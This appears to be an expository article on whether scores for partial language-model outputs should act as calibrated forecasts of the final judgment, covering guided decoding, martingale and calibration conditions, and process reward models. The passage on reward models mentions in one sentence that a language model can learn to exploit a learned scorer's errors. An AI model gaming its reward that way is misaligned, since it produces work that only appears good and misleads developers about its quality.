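# Should value estimates of partial AI outputs behave like calibrated forecasts of the final judgment?

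## Scores for unfinished outputs and how they steer a language model

A large language model writes its answer in small pieces, and a second model can score the unfinished answer along the way. Developers use these scores to steer the model towards answers that will be judged well, to abandon unpromising drafts, and to work out during training which parts of an answer deserve credit. There is less agreement on what the scores should mean. A score could be a forecast of how the finished answer will be judged, accurate on average, or it might only need to rank better drafts above worse ones.

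### How a language model writes

The small pieces are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it adds "all", the probability of "the" coming next rises to 0.77. The program stops when it draws a special end-of-response token.

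The *prefix* is the text so far, including the prompt. Because each token is drawn at random, one prompt can lead to many answers, and a prefix that stops halfway through an answer still has many possible endings, some good and some bad. The *base generator* is the language model without any steering.

### Who judges the finished text

The answer's quality is measured only after that loop ends, when a checker, a reward model or a human rater gives the *final judgment*.

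A checker is a program that usually extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, or runs the generated code against a set of tests, and then returns 1 or 0 (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). Checkers are sometimes wrong. One that compares strings may reject "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. A forecast of the final judgment is therefore a forecast of what the checker will return, including its errors, which is not always the same as whether the answer is right.

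No program can check helpfulness or tone, so developers train a *reward model* to score them. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to give the preferred one the higher score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard design, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a raw reward of 3.2 doesn't correspond to a probability on its own. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable by program wherever possible, because a learned scorer is an approximation and the language model can learn to exploit its errors.

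Both kinds of judge are designed to score complete outputs. An unfinished program will usually fail its tests. A standard reward model can produce a number at every token, but its training uses only the number at the last one. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested seven such models on pairs of answers, showing them only the first half of each. The models picked the better answer between 48% and 60% of the time, where guessing would get 50%, so anyone who wants a useful score for a prefix has to build one for that purpose.

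### Why score a draft early

The most direct reason to score unfinished outputs is to steer the model as it writes. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, train a classifier to estimate, for each candidate next token, the probability that the complete response will be safe. The model can then choose only among tokens whose estimate clears a threshold. A filter applied only to finished responses can block a bad one, but it can't guide the model toward a better one during writing.

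Another reason to score unfinished outputs is to avoid wasting computation on hopeless drafts. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) describes tree search, in which a program grows many partial solutions at once, scores them, discards the weak ones and extends the rest. Errors compound because everything written later builds on the drafts that survived. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that the first third of a text can be enough to rank the candidates.

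Scores for unfinished outputs can also guide training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it produces highly rewarded answers more often, but the reward arrives only at the end, and several common methods spread it evenly over every token. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, equal credit rewards the mistake along with the correction. A running score could instead credit each token with the change in score it caused, but the score would have to be accurate about small changes from one token to the next. *TPPO* (2026) finds that the value estimators in a standard training method fail to track those changes.

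### The value of a prefix, and a small example

Each of these uses relies on the same ideal quantity, the *value function*. For any prefix, it gives the exact average of the final judgment over all the ways the base generator could finish the prefix, weighted by how likely each ending is. When the judgment is pass or fail, the value is the probability of a pass.

In a toy case, the base generator begins its text with A or B, with probability 1/2 each. The finished text passes with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, so these are the values of the two prefixes. Before anything is written, the value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Of 1,000 unsteered texts, 500 are expected to begin with A, of which 400 pass, and 500 with B, of which 100 pass.

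The value of a prefix depends on the generator that continues it. A stronger generator might successfully complete most texts that begin with B, which would raise B's value even though B itself had not changed. Nikulkov also describes value as the expected outcome after continuation, not the intrinsic quality of the text so far.

In the toy example, writing A raises the value from 0.5 to 0.8, so A gets a credit of 0.3. If the text goes on to pass, the remaining tokens share a credit of 0.2. The credits add up to 0.5, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5. *OPPO* (2026) uses this identity to frame the problem of assigning credit as dividing a fixed total among the tokens. If the text fails after A, A still gets 0.3 and the rest of the text gets −0.8, which seems fair because A was a good start.

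A real model has too many possible endings to add up, because their number grows exponentially with length, but the value can be estimated from a sample. A *rollout* is one completion that the base generator writes from the prefix for the judge to rule on, and the average verdict over many rollouts estimates the value. Ten rollouts from A give 8 passes on average, and the estimated value has a standard error of about 0.13. With a hundred rollouts, the standard error falls to 0.04. Running a hundred completions for each candidate token would take far too much compute, so developers usually collect rollouts in advance and train a model to predict the verdict from the prefix. That model's output is a *prefix score*, a term for any number a model assigns to a prefix, whether or not it is close to the value.

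### The basic rule of guided generation

The simplest way to steer with a prefix score takes one multiplication per candidate token. Multiply the token's base probability by the score of the prefix it would lead to, then divide by the sum of these products so that the new probabilities add up to 1. In the toy case, with the exact values as scores:

| First token | Base probability | Score of the new prefix | Product | Guided probability |
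|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

The generator now begins with A four times out of five. Without steering, 500 of every 1,000 texts pass, and 400 of those begin with A. The rule has reproduced this share, so the generator now writes as the base generator would if we discarded all its failures.

Why this holds for the whole text, and not only for the first token, comes down to a cancellation. The two products in the table add up to 0.50, the value of the empty prefix. With exact values this happens at every step: the sum of the products equals the value of the current prefix. Each token's guided probability is then its base probability times (new value ÷ current value). Multiply these along a complete text and every intermediate value appears once on top and once below, leaving

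guided probability of the text = base probability × final judgment ÷ starting value.

Failing texts have judgment 0 and never appear, so passing texts appear twice as often as before (1 ÷ 0.5), with their relative frequencies unchanged. This requires using the scores at every token. If the guidance stopped after the first token, the pass rate would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, compared with 0.5 without guidance and 1 with full guidance.

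Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) state the result more generally in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. The *tilt* is any non-negative weight that multiplies the base probability of each finished output. If the score of a prefix is the average tilt over the base generator's completions of it, the same rule samples exactly from the reweighted distribution. Pass-or-fail judgment is the case where the tilt is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

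Generating complete texts and discarding them until one passes gives the same distribution without any prefix scores. In the toy case that takes two attempts on average, so there is little need for a more complex method. But Rohatgi and colleagues also consider a generator that picks each letter uniformly from a, b and c, where a text passes only if it contains no c. At fifty letters, about one text in 640 million passes. With exact values, the guided rule never writes a c and succeeds on the first attempt. Exact values are usually intractable to compute, though, and the rule may behave differently with approximate ones.

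### FUDGE and controlled decoding

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), short for Future Discriminators for Generation, introduced the rule to work on language models. The method steers a model toward text with a chosen attribute, such as formality, without retraining the model. Yang and Klein derived the rule from Bayes' theorem. The probability of the next token, given that the finished text will have the attribute, is proportional to the token's base probability times the probability of the attribute given the prefix with that token added. They trained a small classifier to estimate the second factor and, to save time, applied it only to the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

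The important choice in FUDGE was to predict the attribute of the finished text rather than of the words already written. One test asked for the second line of a rhyming couplet and used a rule-based checker for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. In one case, the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, FUDGE could have written "clear" straight away, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" in the right place. Over 154 opening lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, the unsteered model never satisfied the checker, a version fine-tuned for the task did so 21% of the time, and FUDGE did so 44% of the time. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, which mostly reflects the checker's limitations.

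*Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, a 2023 Google paper by Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, connected the idea to reinforcement learning. Its "prefix scorer" explicitly approximates the value function, but its sampling rule instead multiplies the base probability by exp(λ × value), where λ sets how strongly the values steer the output. This rule addresses a different problem, which is how best to trade a higher expected verdict at each token against drift from the base generator. In the toy case, λ = 1 gives A a probability of 0.65 and λ = 5 gives it 0.95. The result matches the simple rule's 0.8 only when λ is about 2.31.

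They also tried a cruder method, which samples K short blocks of text from the base generator, keeps the block with the highest score, and repeats. It reached the same reward as choosing among complete answers while using up to ten times fewer candidates. With one-token blocks and K = 2, the toy generator would begin with A three times in four, because it would begin with B only when both draws are B.

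### What it would mean for the score to be a forecast

The *conditional expectation* of the final judgment is its average over the cases consistent with what is already known. For texts that begin with A, it is 0.8. Scores are *calibrated* if the final judgment averages p among prefixes with score p, so 80% of drafts scored 0.8 go on to pass. Scores satisfy the *martingale condition* if the current score equals the average of the next score over the base generator's next steps. For example, a score of 0.5 satisfies it if the next score is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2.

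The exact value function is a conditional expectation, so it meets both conditions. A learned score may meet only one, or neither. Einbinder and colleagues use the martingale condition to prove a limit on how often their safety filter interferes with responses that would have been safe without it. They warn that a learned estimate may violate this condition, so they use held-out safe responses to help set the filter's threshold.

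Nikulkov argues that a good reward model's output at every token should be the conditional expectation of the final reward. Some of the uses above seem to need less than that. Keeping the best of several blocks favours A whether the scores are 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.6. The multiply-and-renormalise rule depends on the ratio of the scores, so 0.9 and 0.6 would make it start with A only 60% of the time. But scores of 1.6 and 0.4 give exactly 80%, as 0.8 and 0.2 do, even though 1.6 can't be a probability of passing. And some *process reward models*, which score a solution step by step, learn whether each step is correct rather than how the solution will turn out. It is therefore unclear whether a useful prefix score must forecast the final judgment.

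## What calibration and the martingale condition each demand

Calibration compares a score with the final judgment, and the martingale condition compares it with the next score. Neither guarantees the other, and a score can be calibrated without carrying any information about which drafts are better.

### The two definitions

Write h for a prefix, S(h) for its score and Y for the final judgment, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Both conditions concern text that the base generator writes without steering. Calibration requires, for every value p that the score takes,

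E[Y | S(h) = p] = p,

where E stands for an average and the bar means "given that". A scorer is calibrated at every step if this holds among prefixes of one token, and again among prefixes of two tokens, and so on.

The martingale condition requires, for every prefix h,

S(h) = the sum, over all next tokens x, of P(x | h) × S(hx),

where P(x | h) is the base probability of x, and hx is the prefix with x added. The *step ratio* is the right-hand side divided by the left, and it equals 1 when the condition holds. A step ratio of 1.2 means that the next score is, on average, 20% higher than the current one.

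The final judgment doesn't appear in the second formula, so a developer can check the martingale condition with only the base generator and the scorer, without finishing any texts. Checking calibration also requires final judgments. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025) call the same condition "temporal consistency" in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*. They train classifiers that predict, for example, from the first few words of a film review whether it is positive.

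### Why the exact value function satisfies both

The proof uses the law of total expectation, under which the average over a population equals the average of its group averages, weighted by group size. If we group all the base generator's possible completions of a prefix h by their next token x, the average verdict in each group is the value of hx, and the group's weight is P(x | h). The weighted average of these values is therefore the value of h, which is the martingale condition. In the toy case, this is the sum that gave the empty prefix its value of 0.5.

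For each prefix with value p, the verdicts average p over its endings. They therefore also average p across all prefixes with value p, so the values are calibrated.

Conversely, if a score satisfies the martingale condition at every prefix and equals the verdict on every finished text, it equals the exact value everywhere and is therefore calibrated at every step. One token before the end, the score must be the average verdict over the possible last tokens, which is the value. One token earlier, it must be the average of those values, which is again the value, and the same argument applies at each step back to the start. Nikulkov proves a version of this in which each score is the prediction of the next score that minimizes expected squared error.

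The argument fails if the last score isn't the true verdict. Suppose a scorer gives 0.5 to the empty prefix, 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B. The average of 0.3 and 0.7 is 0.5, so the martingale condition holds. These scores would be exactly right for a judge who passed 30% of the texts beginning with A and 70% of those beginning with B. But the actual judge passes only 20% of the texts beginning with B, so the score of 0.7 is badly wrong, and comparing the scores with one another can't reveal the error.

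This can happen with learned reward models. Nikulkov's method has no access to the true reward of a response, so it trains the intermediate scores to predict the reward model's score for the finished text. The method assumes that this final score is unbiased, but the intermediate scores can be consistent with it even when it is wrong.

### Calibrated scores with predictable changes

Suppose that in the toy case the generator always writes a filler token after A or B, and that this token doesn't affect the chance of passing. A scorer correctly gives 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, then gives 0.5 to every prefix that ends with the filler.

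This scorer is calibrated at both steps. After the first token, 80% of the texts scored 0.8 pass, and 20% of those scored 0.2 do. After the filler, every text has a score of 0.5, and half of them pass. But anyone who sees a score of 0.8 knows the next score will be 0.5. The step ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 after A and 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 after B.

The law of total expectation doesn't help here because the later groups aren't subdivisions of the earlier ones. After the first token, the scorer separates the texts that begin with A from those that begin with B, but after the filler it groups them together again. Each score is still the correct average over its own group.

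Maystre and colleagues write that any calibrated model should be temporally consistent, which is true if "calibrated" means that the prediction is correct given the entire prefix, as it does in their mathematical setup. Calibration in the ordinary sense groups prefixes only by their score, so a model can be calibrated in this sense without being temporally consistent.

### Four grades of the same demand

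The demands differ in what one holds fixed when averaging the verdicts. The table lists them from weakest to strictest, and each one implies those above it.

| Held fixed | What the score must equal | A scorer that passes here but fails the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The overall pass rate, on average | 0.3 after A, 0.7 after B |
| The current score | The pass rate among prefixes with that score (calibration) | 0.8 or 0.2, then 0.5 after the filler |
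| All scores so far | The pass rate among texts with the same history of scores | 0.5 until the verdict arrives |
| The whole prefix | The pass rate from that exact prefix (the value) | None |

The filler-token scorer fails the third row because 80% of the texts with the history "0.8, then 0.5" pass. A constant 0.5 satisfies that row because every text has the same history. If a scorer satisfies the third row, its changes can't be predicted from the scores alone, but someone who can read the text can predict them better. For example, if the scorer stays at 0.5 and then reports the verdict, a reader who sees A knows that the last score will average 0.8.

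Guided generation relies on the bottom row, the martingale condition at each prefix. The cancellation that makes the basic rule exact happens only if the products at each prefix add up to that prefix's current score. It isn't enough for this to hold on average over many prefixes with the same score. A version of the toy case shows why. In it, one more token finishes the text, the score of a finished text is its verdict, and the constant scorer guides generation. Because A and B have the same score, the guided generator begins with B half the time. It then writes only endings that pass, so half of its passing texts begin with B, compared with only one in five of the base generator's.

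Scores can satisfy the martingale condition without being probabilities. For example, 1.6 and 0.4 satisfy it if the empty prefix has a score of 1 and a passing text has a score of 2. Every score is then twice the true value, and the factor of 2 cancels when the rule divides by the sum of the products, so 1.6 and 0.4 steer as well as 0.8 and 0.2.

### Betting against predictable changes

Philosophers have debated for decades whether a rational person's beliefs must satisfy the martingale condition. Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that they must, in a principle he called Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states the principle in terms of *credence*, or degree of belief: your credence in a claim now, given that your credence in it later will be r, should be r. It follows that your credence now should equal the average of the credences you expect to have later.

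The main argument for the principle is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the text passes, and a trader treats every score from the filler-token scorer as a fair price for it. After A, the trader buys the ticket for $0.80, then sells it back for $0.50 after the filler, losing $0.30 whether or not the text passes. After B, the trader sells a ticket for $0.20, then buys it back for $0.50 after the filler, losing the same amount.

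In this example the later price is certain. When it is only possible, the bookmaker adds a side bet on whether your credence will reach r. Suppose you think this has probability d, and your present credence, given that it happens, is n instead of r. Briggs shows that the bookmaker can arrange the bets so that you lose d × |r − n| whatever happens.

Critics have answered with cases in which following Reflection would be foolish, several of which Briggs collects. In one from David Christensen, you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% confident that you can fly by flapping your arms. Reflection would require you to be 99% confident already. In one from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will later forget this and remember only that you have spaghetti at 10% of your dinners. Reflection would require you to be only 10% confident now that you are eating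 spaghetti.

Briggs's solution is to restrict the principle to cases where you are certain that the evidence you receive will be true and that you will update on it correctly, which includes not forgetting. With that restriction and some idealising assumptions, the principle follows from the laws of probability. In other cases, you should correct for the distortion you expect. If D is the average amount by which a later credence of r will be too high, your credence now, given that later credence, should be r − D. After A in the filler example, the later score of 0.5 will be too low by 0.3, so D is −0.3 and the right score now is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

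The correction also works for a later belief that is only slightly wrong. In another case Briggs discusses, a persuasive magician will convince you completely that a coin landed heads. You are 90% sure that the magician knows how it landed, and otherwise the magician is guessing. The magician's claim therefore has a 95% chance of being right, so your credence in heads, given that you will later be certain of it, should be 0.95.

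On this view, a Dutch book against someone who violates Reflection shows only that they doubt their own future beliefs, and they may have good reason to. Van Fraassen (1995) later defended a more general version of the principle without relying on Dutch books. He was replying to critics whose examples mostly resembled Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair his judgment. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, treats the original principle as one about learning, or about favourable changes of belief more generally.

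When prefix scores fail the martingale condition, at least one of them is not the exact value, but the failure doesn't show which one. The filler-token scorer, like the diner who forgets the spaghetti, loses information it had earlier. Its score of 0.8 after A is right, and the later 0.5 should be fixed. Lowering the 0.8 to 0.5 would also remove the predictable change, but it would discard the information in the earlier score.

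### Why a calibrated record proves little

Reflection is about successive forecasts of one event, while most of the older literature on calibration is about a long series of different events, each forecast once. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considers a forecaster who each day gives a probability of rain, having seen the weather on all earlier days. The forecaster is *coherent*, meaning that all of their probabilities obey the laws of probability.

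Dawid proves that such a forecaster must expect to be calibrated on the days selected by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew when making each forecast, not just on the days with a given forecast. If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain that the gap between the proportion of rainy days and the average forecast on those days will shrink to zero.

The proof uses a martingale. On each selected day, the error is the weather, recorded as 1 or 0, minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the error averages zero given everything that came before. The running total of these errors, with the first divided by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, is therefore a martingale. A single error has a variance of at most 1/4, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so the variance of the total never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41. A martingale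 with bounded variance converges to a limit, and a standard lemma then shows that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

This requirement is stricter than ordinary calibration because the tester can choose the test days. For prefixes, one permitted rule is to select only texts whose score was 0.8 one token ago. The filler-token scorer now gives all of these texts 0.5, but 80% of them pass.

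Dawid thought the theorem was bad news for the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated and know it, but a coherent forecaster must assign zero probability to being miscalibrated, however strong the evidence. He added that the problem would be harmless for a statistical system built to output probabilities, because its users would modify or discard it once its predictions failed to match what happened. A learned prefix score is such a system. The theorem describes what a coherent forecaster believes about their own record, and it gives a developer no reason to skip measuring the scorer's calibration.

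Dawid's result also assumes memory and feedback that most scorers lack. In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane pointed out that Dawid's forecaster has a perfect memory. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a coherent forecaster who learns the outcome of every earlier event always expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, a forecaster who regards the events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated only if they also regard them as independent. A scorer whose weights are fixed after training receives no feedback while it is in use.

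A calibrated record is not in itself evidence of skill, because a forecaster can be calibrated without understanding what they are forecasting. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who sees past outcomes and chooses forecasts partly at random can bring the stated probabilities as close as they like to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of outcomes. The randomness is necessary, because any forecaster who doesn't randomise will fail on some sequence. For instance, if it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

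If the overall pass rate is known and stable, a prefix scorer that gives every prefix that rate is calibrated. In the toy case, the rate is 0.5. This constant score also satisfies the martingale condition at every step before the verdict arrives, but it doesn't distinguish A from B.

### Informativeness as a separate demand

The *Brier score* detects the difference. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend it over calibration for testing expertise, and explain why by splitting it into two parts:

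Brier score = calibration error + refinement.

To compute them, sort the texts into groups with the same score. The calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's score and its pass rate. Refinement is the average variance of the verdicts within the groups, which for a group with pass rate q is q(1 − q). A low refinement term means that the scorer has put similar texts together. The results for four scorers, after the first token of the toy case, are:

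| Scores for A and B | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.085 | 0.16 | 0.245 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The scorer with 0.9 and 0.6 ranks A above B but has almost the same Brier score as the constant. The one with 0.3 and 0.7 has the worst score of all, although it separates A from B perfectly. Replacing each score with the pass rate of its group repairs both scorers, giving the exact values, 0.8 and 0.2. No similar replacement improves the constant, because it already equals the pass rate of its only group. Zhu and Ebert likewise write that statistical correction can fix a weather forecast's reliability, but not its ability to separate cases that turn out differently.

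Foster and Hart show that the repair can be made while the forecasts are still coming in, by replacing each forecast with the average outcome on the earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration error, whatever the sequence of outcomes. The corrected forecasts aren't guaranteed to be calibrated, but Foster and Hart also give a randomised procedure whose forecasts are calibrated.

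Weather forecasters often use a version with three terms, which Murphy introduced in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). *Uncertainty* is the overall variance of the outcomes, 0.25 in the toy case. *Reliability* is the calibration error. *Resolution* is the variance of the groups' pass rates around the overall rate. The pass rates after A and B are each 0.3 away from 0.5, so the resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. The Brier score is uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability, here 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16.

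The filler-token scorer's calibration error is zero both before and after the filler, but its Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.25. With exact values, the Brier score never worsens as a text grows, because a longer prefix contains everything in the shorter one. The Brier score can also serve as a training loss because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true probability.

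### How much a consistent score should move

The martingale condition leaves the direction of the next change unpredictable, but it fixes how much the score should move in total. If the score starts at p and ends at the verdict Y, then Y − p is the sum of all the changes. Its square contains the square of each change plus products of pairs of different changes.

The products average zero. At the time of the later change in any pair, the earlier one is already a fixed number, and the martingale condition makes the later one average zero from whatever prefix the text has reached. Only the squares are left. The average of (Y − p)² is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², because the text passes with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p. This simplifies to p(1 − p), so

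expected sum of squared changes = p(1 − p).

In the toy case, p is 0.5 and the total should be 0.25. The first token raises or lowers the exact value by 0.3, which contributes 0.3² = 0.09. After A, the value rises by 0.2 with probability 0.8 or falls by 0.8 with probability 0.2, which contributes 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. After B, the directions are reversed and the contribution is also 0.16. The total is therefore 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The identity doesn't depend on the number of steps, so splitting the rest of the text into a thousand tokens would divide the 0.16 among them without changing the sum.

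These two contributions are also the resolution and the refinement after the first token. For exact values, the expected squared movement up to any point in the text equals the uncertainty about the verdict already removed, and the expected squared movement still to come equals the uncertainty that remains. A score that stays at 0.5 until it jumps to the verdict at the end also has a total of 0.25, all from the last step. The total therefore doesn't distinguish an informative score from a useless one, but the timing of the movement does. The filler-token scorer moves too much. It has an extra change of 0.3 at the filler and then jumps from 0.5 to the verdict, for a total of 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.43.

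In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derive the identity one step at a time and use it to test whether people's changing beliefs are rational. They measure the uncertainty of a belief s as s(1 − s). When s changes to s′, the squared change minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2s − 1)(s − s′), which averages zero if the changes are unpredictable. For a verdict on a numerical scale, such as a reward model's score, variance replaces s(1 − s), and the expected squared changes add up to the variance of the final score.

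The formula also shows that the identity can hold even when changes in the score are predictable. At s = 0.5 the factor 2s − 1 is zero, so any change from there satisfies the identity exactly. A score that always rose from 0.5 to 0.75 would be completely predictable, but its squared change of 0.0625 would still equal the reduction in uncertainty, from 0.25 to 0.1875.

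## Deciding what a prefix score should stand for

Before training a scorer, a developer has to decide what its scores will mean. Suppose a generator gets a step wrong in a maths problem, but corrects nine in ten of its mistakes before the end. Just after the wrong step, a forecast of the final judgment is 0.9, while a score for the step itself is 0. Both can be accurate, because the forecast is the chance that the finished solution will be judged correct, and the step score only covers work already written.

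The choice can reverse the ranking of two steps. Suppose the generator is equally likely to write this wrong step or a correct one that leads into algebra it usually gets wrong, so that only 20% of the correct step's continuations pass. Suppose also that nothing steers the generator after this step. If the scores are 0 and 1 for correctness, the basic rule always chooses the correct step, and 20% of the texts pass. If the scores are the forecasts, 0.9 and 0.2, the rule chooses the wrong step 82% of the time, and 77% of the texts pass. But most of those passing texts contain a mistake and its repair, which a teacher preparing a model solution might not want.

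### The case for judging steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of label on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For an *outcome-supervised* scorer, every step of a solution was labeled by whether the final answer was right. For a *process-supervised* scorer, people marked the first major mistake, and every step from there on counted as incorrect, even if the solution later recovered.

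A generator trained only on feedback about final answers got 23.5% of the test problems wrong, nearly matching the 22.3% for one that imitated human-written solutions. Its reasoning seems to have been worse. Among solutions with a right answer, annotators found mistakes in 19.8% of its solutions and 11.4% of the imitator's, although they disagreed often enough to make both figures rough. Using a process-supervised scorer to train the imitator further and choose among its answers lowered the share of these solutions with mistakes to 3.8%. Using an outcome-supervised scorer the same way lowered it to 3.4%.

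That last result is less surprising given that the outcome-supervised scorers' predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the outcome labels they were trained on. This closer agreement could arise if the generator rarely recovered from a mistake, since a good forecast would then fall close to 0 at the first wrong step. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to their dataset.

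In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on MATH, a set of harder problems. Human labellers rated 800,000 steps, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. When choosing from a large pool of solutions to each problem, the scorer trained on step labels picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. Its lead over the scorer trained on final answers grew with the size of the pool. Step labels also did better when smaller scorers were trained on identical sets of solutions. A wrong final answer shows that a solution contains a mistake, and step labels also show where it is.

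These experiments, however, ranked finished solutions and compared the scorers on final answers. They show that step labels are an efficient way to teach a scorer to recognise good solutions, but not that the score of a partial solution should ignore how the generator is likely to continue.

### The case for forecasting

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) argue in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* that guided generation should look ahead, and so should prioritize the correctness of the final answer over that of the steps so far. They concede that people could label steps for helpfulness as well as correctness, but this would take even more work, whereas outcome labels need only the final answer.

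Recent evidence from search supports them. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, ran a search that kept four drafts and tried eight continuations of each. On 500 MATH problems, the search found the right answer 75.2% of the time with an outcome-trained scorer and 59.8% with one trained on step labels. The two scorers used different training data, which may explain part of the gap. A larger scorer trained on many more step labels reached 74.0%.

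Developers describe some scorers as judges of steps, but these scorers are closer to forecasts because their labels come from rollouts. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran eight completions from each step and labelled the step correct if at least one reached the right answer. In the opening example, all eight completions from the wrong step would fail only once in 100 million times, so that step would almost always be labelled correct. All eight from the correct step would fail 17% of the time, and in those cases the step would be labelled wrong.

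They then compared scorers trained on labels from rollouts, from a language model acting as judge, and from people. In one test, the scorers looked for the first mistake in solutions from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 that human experts had marked. The F1 score for this test balances accuracy on solutions with a mistake against accuracy on those without one. In the other test, the scorers chose the best of eight solutions.

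| Source of the labels | F1 score for finding the first mistake | Right answers when choosing among eight |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The three scorers rank in opposite orders in the two columns, as one would expect if a scorer learns to forecast from rollout labels. But the differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers beat all three scorers, at 66.2%.

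Zhang, Zheng and colleagues wanted a model that judges steps, so they kept only the solutions (about 40% of the data) for which the rollouts and the language-model judge agreed on where the mistake was. This filter doesn't suit a forecast, because it removes solutions in which the generator makes a mistake and usually recovers.

The meaning of the scores also determines how to combine them. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps were, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues scored solutions this way. Forecasts already take the earlier text into account, so multiplying them doesn't give a useful probability. If the forecasts for a text that passes are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, their product is 0.4, although the last score already equals the verdict. In the Qwen experiments, the last score worked best for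 scorers trained on rollouts, and the product or the minimum worked better for other scorers.

### Scores that can't rise, and scores that can

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) use conditional reward modelling to try to tie judgments of steps to the final outcome. For each step, their scorer estimates h, the probability that the step makes a right answer unreachable, given that one was still reachable before it. The prefix score is the product of (1 − h) over the steps so far.

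Such a score can fall but never rise, so wherever it might fall, its average next value is lower than its current value. It therefore satisfies the martingale condition only where it stays constant. It also starts at 1 for every problem, however hard. In the toy case, A and B can both still lead to a pass, so their exact scores would both be 1. The learned scores rank drafts better than that suggests. In a search on MATH problems with a hundred samples, the method found the right answer 63.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for an outcome-trained scorer.

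Gan and colleagues object that modern generators often correct themselves. Their own scorer estimates two probabilities for each step: a *break* probability, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a *repair* probability, that it fixes an error already there. The score is then

new score = old score × (1 − break) + (1 − old score) × repair.

Setting the repair probability to zero lowered the accuracy of their search from 72.2% to 68.9%, averaged over two sets of problems. Even when the score allows for repair, it describes the current state of the reasoning, not its likely future. After the repairable mistake in the opening example, the score should fall to 0 and return to 1 only when the repair appears in the text, even though the repair was 90% likely all along.

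This scorer's strengths depended heavily on its training labels. Trained only on outcomes, it reached 69.5% in search, compared with 59.7% when trained only on step labels. For finding mistakes, step labels alone were slightly better, with an F1 score of 58.3 against 56.2 for outcomes alone. Training on both gave the best results on both tasks.

### Rewarding progress

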